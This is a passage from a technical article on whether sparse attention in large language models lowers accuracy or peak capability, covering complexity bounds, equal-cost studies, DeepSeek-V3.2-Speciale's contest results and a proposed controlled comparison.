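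Li and colleagues got a similar result with the same model, using selectors trained on the prediction error. Limited to reading 4,096 tokens, the model scored 71.7 on AIME 2024, against 71.3 with full attention. At 2,048 tokens, it scored 13 points higher with these selectors than with selectors trained by imitation. Quest solved no AIME problems at that limit in their tests, so its results also vary with the set-up.

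With ideal selection, errors didn't seem to accumulate. Joshi and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B on AIME 2025 problems, where its answers averaged about 25,000 tokens. The model lost no accuracy when it attended to as little as 1% of the text, and its answers became only slightly longer. Li compared the next-token predictions of sparse and full attention over 1,024 generated tokens, and the difference did not grow for any method tested.

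*Lil* (2026) reports that imposing sparse attention on a model can increase total computation, because the model often writes much more to make up for lost information. Stopping generation once the model no longer gained information cut the number of tokens by up to 90 percent, with a loss of accuracy below 2 percent.

Software agents run even longer. Joshi and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B repair bugs in Django, a web framework, in runs that averaged about 67 steps. On the 58 tasks where every version produced a testable patch, the model fixed 45 with full attention, 46 when it read a fifth of the text, and 44 when it read a fiftieth. When 12 more tasks with runs that reached the step limit are included, the model fixed 50 of 70 with full attention and 47 with each sparse version, because the sparse versions more often got stuck repeating commands. The researchers left out another 44 tasks,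 many because of server crashes, so small differences mean little.

### Must a model compare every pair?

Some tasks require comparing every part of a text with every other part. Josh Alman and Hantao Yu proved in 2024 that a Transformer with full attention can find the most similar pair among many documents. They also proved that, under a common conjecture, no model can do this in truly subquadratic time, meaning time that grows like the input length to some power below two.

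The conjecture is the strong exponential time hypothesis. Roughly, it is that no algorithm for finding values that make a logical formula with n variables true does much better in general than trying all 2ⁿ combinations. If the hypothesis is true, no truly subquadratic algorithm can find two vectors with a dot product of zero in a large set, once the vectors have enough entries. The link to documents is easiest to see for the least similar pair. If each vector marks which words a document contains, a dot product of zero means that two documents share no words, so finding the least similar pair would solve the vector problem.

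The theorem applies to models that use only windows or only linear attention, because their work grows in proportion to the length of the text. It also applies to tree searches whose work per token grows with the logarithm of the length. It doesn't apply to DSA, whose indexer compares every token with every earlier one. Each comparison takes many times less computation than in full attention, but the total still grows with the square of the length. Hybrids with some full-attention layers are exempt for the same reason.

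DSA can still fail at the task despite being exempt. Its indexer has to rank the right match among the top 2,048 tokens, using smaller and less precise vectors than the main attention uses. If a task depends on many more than 2,048 tokens at once, one layer can't attend to them all, however good the ranking is.

Li proves that once a head knows all the attention weights, the number of values it must read depends on the permitted error and the chance of exceeding it, but not on the length of the text. For an error of 10 percent of the typical size of the values, with 95 percent reliability, his formula gives roughly 900 values. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The difficulty is finding the right tokens, for which Li's method scans 4-bit copies of every key, much as DSA's indexer does.

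Worst-case limits may rarely matter for ordinary text. The theorem is about inputs with no pattern that a search could exploit, while real documents have topics, names and repeated phrases that group related passages together. An approximate answer is often enough, and most questions compare one request with the text, which takes work proportional to the text's length. In Li's tests, a text four times as long required reading only 36 percent more keys. Finding the two most similar clauses in thousands of nearly identical contracts is much closer to the worst case.

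### Can skipping text help?

Irrelevant tokens can take weight away from relevant ones in full attention. Suppose a relevant token has a score of 8 and all others have a score of 0. The relevant token gets 75 percent of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only 3 percent in a text of 100,000. If the head attends to just the relevant token and 2,047 others, the relevant token's weight rises to 59 percent. The formula at the start of this section gives an ε of 0.95 for this case, because sparse attention's output is far from full attention's. That doesn't make the sparse output worse, since full attention's output is mostly noise here.

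Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that full attention is unsuited to long texts. A head's output is a single vector with d entries, so it cannot preserve every difference between the weights of more than d + 1 tokens. The mathematics is right, but it doesn't show that skipping tokens is harmless. In the word-counting example, the output is a single number that still depends on all 100,000 tokens.

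Some trained models seem to benefit from ignoring weak matches. *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (2026) describes a form of attention that removes scores below a threshold. This method found two or four needles more reliably than ordinary softmax attention, and its lead grew with the length of the text. In the test by Dai and colleagues that kept full attention in the first two layers of Llama-3.1-8B, selecting tokens by their true weights raised perplexity by 5.4 percent, while using the trained indexer raised it by 3 percent. This again suggests that a large weight doesn't always make a token useful.

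A more direct test is to hide text from a model without changing its weights. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* describes a prompt that makes a model list the parts of a text it needs, and software then hides the rest. The researchers also ran the prompt without hiding anything. If irrelevant text seriously distracted the model, hiding it should raise the scores.

| | Gemma-4-31B, all visible | Gemma-4-31B, rest hidden | Qwen-3.6-27B, all visible | Qwen-3.6-27B, rest hidden |
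|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in one place | 93.0 | 91.8 | 92.8 | 91.2 |
| Answer in several places | 75.1 | 71.7 | 69.1 | 66.1 |
| Questions about code repositories | 74.1 | 68.5 | 72.2 | 81.5 |

Hiding text lowered both averages in both models, and the loss was larger when the answer depended on several parts of the text. On the task in the last row, which is included in the first average, hiding text raised Qwen's score by 9 points and lowered Gemma's by 6, so the extra text may distract some models on some tasks. The model trained with InfLLM-V2 also did better on RULER when it switched to full attention.

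## Does sparse attention lower the best performance a model can reach?

Peak capability, often called peak intelligence, is the best result a model can reach on hard tasks, regardless of cost. A model with sparse attention might do worse than a full-attention model of the same size with the same data, training and thinking length, but no published experiment has made this comparison among the strongest models. If both models have the same total budget, the sparse model might still do better because it can use the savings for more thinking. Most of the evidence at equal cost favours sparse attention, though only up to the budgets researchers have tested.

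### Equal thinking and equal cost

Suppose a full-attention model solves a hard problem in 30 percent of its attempts, and an otherwise identical sparse-attention model solves it in 27 percent. Each sparse attempt costs a third as much, and a checker, such as a set of software tests, can identify a correct solution. For the price of one full-attention attempt, the sparse model gets three attempts, with a 61 percent chance (1 − 0.73³) that at least one succeeds.

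If r sparse attempts cost as much as one full-attention attempt, the sparse model does better at that price when:

1 − (1 − q)ʳ > p

Here p and q are the success rates of a single attempt with full and sparse attention. With p = 30 percent and r = 3, the sparse model does better if q is above about 11 percent. The formula assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently.

The result can reverse if sparse attention makes some problems impossible rather than slightly harder. The table gives the expected percentage of problems solved. In the third column, the sparse model has a 27 percent success rate on every problem. In the last column, it has the same rate on 90 percent of the problems and can never solve the rest.

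| Budget per problem, in full-attention attempts | Full attention | Sparse, all solvable | Sparse, a tenth impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 61.1 | 55.0 |
| 4 | 76.0 | 97.7 | 87.9 |
| 7 | 91.8 | 99.9 | 89.9 |
| 20 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 90.0 |

With only a few attempts, the sparse model does better in both cases. From seven attempts on, the full-attention model does better than the sparse model that can never solve some problems, and further attempts don't let that sparse model catch up. The best performance a model can reach therefore depends less on its average success rate than on which problems it can solve at all.

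A small loss can also matter more when there is no checker. A common substitute is to take the most frequent answer from many attempts. Suppose full attention gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and the most common wrong answer 28 percent of the time. With enough attempts, the right answer will be the most frequent. If sparse attention lowers the right answer's share to 27 percent and leaves the wrong one's at 28, the wrong answer will be the most frequent instead, and extra attempts make that more certain.

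### The case for a lower peak

In principle, full attention can do nearly everything that sparse attention can, because it can learn to give irrelevant tokens almost no weight. A sparse layer can't use a token that its selector skips. With unlimited training, a full-attention model should therefore perform about as well as a sparse one, or better.

The risk seems greatest on hard problems. A difficult proof or an obscure software bug may depend on an unusual connection between two distant passages, and the indexer may rank the needed passage too low to select it. Such connections are rare, so missing them would barely change the training loss or an average score. This is a plausible argument rather than a measured effect, although the lower scores on multi-hop tasks are consistent with it.

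MiniMax's experience is the best-known example of a loss that appeared late. *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* (李, 2026), a Chinese survey of attention designs, reports that the company ran about 3,700 pretraining experiments before it trained MiniMax-01. It still missed a weakness in multi-hop reasoning that later helped persuade it to return to full attention for M2. At the time, MiniMax argued that more efficient kinds of attention could not yet reliably beat full attention in a real product. MiniMax-01 used linear attention, but selecting which tokens to attend to could also have weaknesses that small experiments miss.

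A small average loss from sparse attention can hide a large loss on long inputs. *Native Position Reindexing for Sparse Attention* (2026) started from one checkpoint of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and trained two versions on the same 50 billion tokens, one with full attention and one with MiniMax's block selection. The sparse version scored 1.0 point lower on average over 15 benchmarks, though the loss varied among them. After further training on long texts, one of several sparse recipes scored 94.6 at 4,000 tokens, against 93.9 for full attention, but only 45.5 at 64,000 tokens, against 72.0. This sparse model was a baseline for a different method, and MiniMax hadn't published its learning rates, so a better-tuned version might lose less. MiniMax's own converted model matched full attention on RULER at 128,000 tokens.

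Easy benchmarks can also hide a loss in quality. If a sparse model already scores 99 percent on a test, an otherwise identical model with full attention could score at most one point higher, even if it were much better on harder problems.

### The case against a lower peak

*DeepSeek-V3.2* lists full attention as one of three reasons why open models trailed closed ones on complex tasks, along with too little post-training and weak generalisation in agents. Reinforcement learning requires a model to write many long answers, so cheaper attention allows more training for the same money. DeepSeek's post-training budget for V3.2 was more than 10 percent of the pretraining cost, and performance was still improving as it extended reinforcement learning. Sparse attention could therefore raise the best performance a developer can afford, even if an otherwise identical model with full attention and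 equal training would do slightly better.

A developer may also be able to train a model with sparse attention and use full attention only when the extra computation is acceptable. *DashAttention* (2026) tested this with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. With full attention switched on, the sparse-trained models averaged 33.8, 37.0 and 48.7 on HELMET's long-text tasks, compared with 32.5, 37.4 and 47.7 for models trained with full attention. Sparse training evidently didn't prevent these models from learning to use long texts. Switching to full attention had mixed results for InfLLM-V2's model, which gained on RULER but lost about 2 points on long reasoning.

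The large comparisons also show no clear sign of a general decline. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and its full-attention predecessor had similar scores, and *MiniMax Sparse Attention* describes the remaining gaps as specific to individual benchmarks rather than concentrated in one ability. These results are stronger evidence against a large loss on ordinary tasks than against a small loss on the hardest ones.

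### DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is an experimental version of V3.2 that DeepSeek trained to find out how well a sparse model can perform. DeepSeek trained it only on reasoning data, reduced the penalty for long answers, and added training data and a reward method for mathematical proofs. It uses the same DSA as V3.2.

Speciale reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with 35 of 42 points, getting full marks on five problems and none on the sixth. It also reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, where its 492 of 600 points would have placed it tenth. It solved 10 of 12 problems at the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, enough for second place.

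DeepSeek used many attempts to get these results. For each informatics problem, the model wrote 500 candidate solutions. DeepSeek removed those that failed the sample tests, those that were too long and those where the model gave up. It then submitted the contest maximum of 50, choosing the ones with the longest reasoning. For the programming finals, it started from 32 candidates per problem. On the mathematics problems, the model repeatedly checked and revised its own proofs. It had no tools or internet access.

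The table compares Speciale with ordinary V3.2 and two leading closed models of the time. The number in brackets is the average output length in thousands of tokens. IMOAnswerBench contains olympiad-style problems with short answers.

| Test | GPT-5 High | Gemini 3 Pro | V3.2 | Speciale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 94.6 (13) | 95.0 (15) | 93.1 (16) | 96.0 (23) |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 88.3 (16) | 97.5 (16) | 92.5 (19) | 99.2 (27) |
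| HMMT, November 2025 | 89.2 (20) | 93.3 (15) | 90.2 (18) | 94.4 (25) |
| IMOAnswerBench | 76.0 (31) | 83.3 (18) | 78.3 (27) | 84.5 (45) |
| LiveCodeBench | 84.5 (13) | 90.7 (13) | 83.3 (16) | 88.7 (27) |
| Codeforces rating | 2537 (29) | 2708 (22) | 2386 (42) | 2701 (77) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 85.7 (8) | 91.9 (8) | 82.4 (7) | 85.7 (16) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 26.3 (15) | 37.7 (15) | 25.1 (21) | 30.6 (35) |

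Speciale beat GPT-5 on seven tests and tied it on GPQA-Diamond. It beat Gemini 3 Pro on the four mathematics tests and trailed it on the other four, though by only 7 rating points on Codeforces. But it generated 1.5 to 3.5 times as many tokens as Gemini on every test.

Unlike most short benchmarks, these tests involve enough text that DSA has to leave some of it out. Near the end of a 77,000-token answer, each token can read at most 2.7 percent of the text in any one layer. The results show that a model can solve very hard problems while skipping most of its own earlier reasoning. But there is no full-attention version of Speciale to compare it with, so we can't tell whether the skipping hurt performance. A full-attention version might have scored higher or needed fewer tokens.

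The long answers aren't good evidence against DSA either. Kimi K2 Thinking, which uses full attention, wrote 24,000 tokens on AIME and 31,000 on the February HMMT, slightly more than Speciale. DeepSeek attributes its models' weaker knowledge to less pretraining computation and treats their long reasoning as a separate problem that it plans to work on.

The gap between V3.2 and Speciale also gives an idea of how much scores can rise with longer thinking. On IMOAnswerBench, Speciale used 1.7 times as many tokens and scored 6.2 points higher. If sparse attention cut the cost of each token by 40 percent, Speciale's longer answers would cost about as much as V3.2's would with full attention. A loss of one or two points from sparse attention would then be worth accepting. This is only a rough guide, since the two models were also trained differently.

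### What researchers found at equal cost

Several studies measure whether the savings buy better answers. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, count both arithmetic and memory traffic:

cost = arithmetic operations + I × memory read

The factor I is the number of operations a chip can do in the time it takes to read one unit of memory. For answers longer than about 4,000 tokens, they estimate that attention uses 10 to 1,000 times as many resources as the rest of the model. This assumes a busy server, where each read of the weights serves many users.

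Long answers benefit most because full attention reads every earlier token for each new one. Generating a 32,000-token answer this way takes about 512 million reads of cached tokens in each layer (32,000² / 2). If each new token reads only 1,000 earlier ones, the total is about 32 million, one-sixteenth as many.

Sadhukhan and colleagues tested Qwen3 models on AIME 2024, using an ideal selector and choosing the best settings for each problem in hindsight, so the gains they found are an upper bound. Sparse attention raised the share of problems solved by up to 60 points at low compute budgets and by about 5 points, or one or two problems, at high ones. The low-budget results exaggerate the benefit, presumably because the full-attention model often has to stop before it finishes reasoning.

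A practical selector based on each block's average key still gained 45 points at low budgets, and it matched full attention's accuracy with 8.6 times fewer resources. A sliding window did much worse, beating full attention only at very low accuracy, so reducing attention's compute isn't enough by itself to improve reasoning.

As the compute budget grew, the best use of the extra compute was mostly to generate more tokens. When many attempts were sampled, the best way to use each doubling of the budget was to generate 1.74 times as many tokens but read only 1.18 times as many at each step.

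Łańcucki, Staniszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression*, got similar results by deleting tokens from the cache. Each head marks tokens that it predicts will not be needed, keeps them for another 256 steps so that the model can absorb their information, and then deletes them. Training the model for about 1,000 steps to imitate the predictions of its original version was enough to shrink the cache eightfold.

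They then compared models with the same limit on cache reads, a stand-in for running time. Within that limit, a model with a smaller cache could write longer answers or try more of them. Averaged over several limits, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model gained 9.1 points on AIME 2024, 7.6 on GPQA-Diamond and 9.6 on LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench score counts a problem as solved if any attempt passes the tests, so it measures what a model can reach when a perfect checker picks from its attempts.

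When Nawrot and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 models at 128,000 tokens, only models with very sparse attention were among the best for the compute they used. For prefill, when the model processes the prompt, the best settings skipped 80 to 93 percent of the attention computation, and skipping 95 percent was too much. For decode, when the model generates the answer, skipping even 95 percent was better than switching to a smaller full-attention model. The benefit was smaller for Gemma 3, whose sliding-window layers already avoid much of the computation.

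Developers can also use the computation that sparse attention saves during training to add more attention heads. *Mixture of Sparse Attention* (2025) did this, giving its models heads that each learn which tokens to read, and kept four full-attention heads in each layer. With the same training computation, these models predicted text better than models with only full attention. Models with a fixed sparse pattern or an older way of grouping tokens did worse than full attention at every level of sparsity. The benefit for the same computation therefore depends on how well a model selects tokens, in training as well as in use.

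### Longer answers can use up the savings

An equal-cost comparison must count the whole answer, because sparse attention can make a model write more. *Lil* applied five sparse attention methods to three already trained models and tested them on problems from three sets of mathematics tests. Answers were up to 90 percent longer than with full attention. At that length, a sparse method saves money only if it cuts the cost per token by more than 47 percent.

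The researchers also compressed the answers with a standard algorithm that replaces repeated text with short references. The sparse models' answers shrank much more, so much of the extra text was repetition. When a model could read very few tokens, it repeated itself while trying to recover lost information. When it could read more, it sometimes found the answer, kept checking it, and then continued as if it had not yet answered.

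Better selection reduces the problem. *Less Is More* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024 and found that existing sparse methods often lengthened the answers. Its own method, which has all heads share one selection of tokens, kept answers close to their full-attention length. *SeerAttention-R* tested Qwen3-14B with ideal block selection. The model lost no accuracy on any task when it could read about 2,000 tokens per step, but it lost some on AIME at 1,000, especially with large blocks. On these problems, much of the harm from imposed methods must therefore come from choosing the wrong tokens.

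*Sparse Attention with Entropy-Triggered KV Refresh* (2026) found that sparse attention does the most damage when the model is unsure which token to write next. A small error can then send the reasoning in a different direction. The paper's method refreshes the cache at these moments, which raised accuracy by up to 18 points and shortened answers by up to 49 percent compared with Quest alone.

None of these studies tested a model that learned to reason with sparse attention, and *Lil* explicitly excludes NSA and DSA. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp wrote shorter reasoning than its full-attention predecessor, so selection doesn't always lengthen answers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports, though, that the later V3.2 model often checked its work needlessly in agent tasks and ran past its 128,000-token limit. This resembles the repeated checking that *Lil* describes, but reinforcement learning can also cause it. Only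 a comparison with an otherwise identical full-attention model could separate the two causes.

### What the strongest models use

By late 2026, leading open-weight models had largely moved away from using full attention in every layer.

| Model | Total parameters | How it reads distant text |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | linear attention and some full-attention layers |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | an indexer selects entries |
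| GLM-5.3-Flash | not listed here | 34 linear layers and 11 layers with a form of DSA |
| MiniMax M3 | 428 billion | block selection |

Kimi K3 combines a linear method called Kimi Delta Attention with full-attention layers that use multi-head latent attention (Raschka, 2026, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). It doesn't use top-k selection. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* model card lists the same 2.8 trillion parameters for the newer model, which probably keeps the same attention design.

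The larger GLM-5.3 uses DSA, like the GLM-5 models before it. GLM-5.3-Flash combines linear attention from Kimi with selection from DeepSeek. Alibaba made a similar change in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has three linear-attention layers for each layer that uses selection. In earlier versions, that fourth layer used full attention. 李 sees a wider trend of selection replacing the few full-attention layers in hybrid models.

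These models perform well on hard tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports scores comparable to those of closed frontier models on several standard agent benchmarks, and to Kimi K3's on reasoning. The model still trails much larger ones on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose scientific tasks require expert knowledge. DeepSeek links that gap to knowledge and model size, but without a full-attention version of the model to compare, it can't rule out that sparse attention contributes.

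Closed developers have disclosed much less. OpenAI published work on sparse Transformers in 2019 and used the technique in GPT-3. According to Ars Technica's *DeepSeek tests “sparse attention” to slash AI processing costs* (2025), some other prominent models probably use it too. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models and Google's Gemma models have window layers, but this doesn't show what kind of attention the companies' closed flagships use.

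Widespread adoption is good evidence that sparse attention is worth using, but weak evidence about whether it limits a model's best performance, because developers weigh speed, price and memory use as well as scores. MiniMax's switch to sparse attention for M3, for example, would make sense even if it slightly lowered the best possible score. A decision against sparse attention isn't clear evidence that it harms quality either, since MiniMax chose full attention for M2 partly because of immature software.

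### The missing experiment

A direct test would require two frontier-scale models that differ only in their attention. The developer would train both from scratch on the same data, one with full attention and one with selection, and then give both the same kind of reinforcement learning. No existing comparison meets all these conditions. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp had extra continued training, and MiniMax's 109B models had no reinforcement learning.

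The second training run would be very expensive. With V3.2's dimensions and training texts of 65,536 tokens, a forward pass through the whole model requires about 71 billion multiplications per token with DSA and about 119 billion with full attention, or 1.7 times as many. The developer could save money by training first on short texts, for which the two kinds of attention require nearly the same amount of computation, but the long-text stage and reinforcement learning would still be expensive.

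Reinforcement learning needs two comparisons between sparse and dense models. One should give both models the same number of training answers, so that any difference comes from attention or chance. The other should give them the same training budget, which could let the sparse model train on more answers, as DeepSeek's argument assumes. The developer should also tune the settings for each model separately, because Zhipu AI's early failures with DSA came from a non-deterministic selection routine.

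The tests should be hard enough that neither model comes close to a perfect score. Useful tasks would include repairing large software projects, researching questions that require evidence from many documents, and writing long proofs in which early steps matter much later. Each task should span hundreds of thousands of tokens, so that the sparse model skips nearly all of the text at each step.

Small benchmarks can't reliably detect a small loss. If two models each solve about half of 500 tasks in one attempt, chance alone gives the difference between their scores a standard error of about 3 points. Reducing that to 1 point would take 5,000 tasks. It would help to test both models on the same tasks and repeat each task many times. Repeating the training runs would also help, but few developers could afford to do that at full scale.

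The results should show how each model's score changes with thinking length, number of attempts and total cost. If the full-attention model solves some problems that its sparse twin never solves, however many attempts the twin gets, sparse attention lowers the best performance the model can reach. If the sparse model eventually solves the same problems, it only needs more attempts or longer reasoning, and its lower cost per token may offset the extra tokens. Running the sparse-trained model with full attention on the problems it still fails would also help show whether the failures come from the text that sparse attention skipped or from the training.
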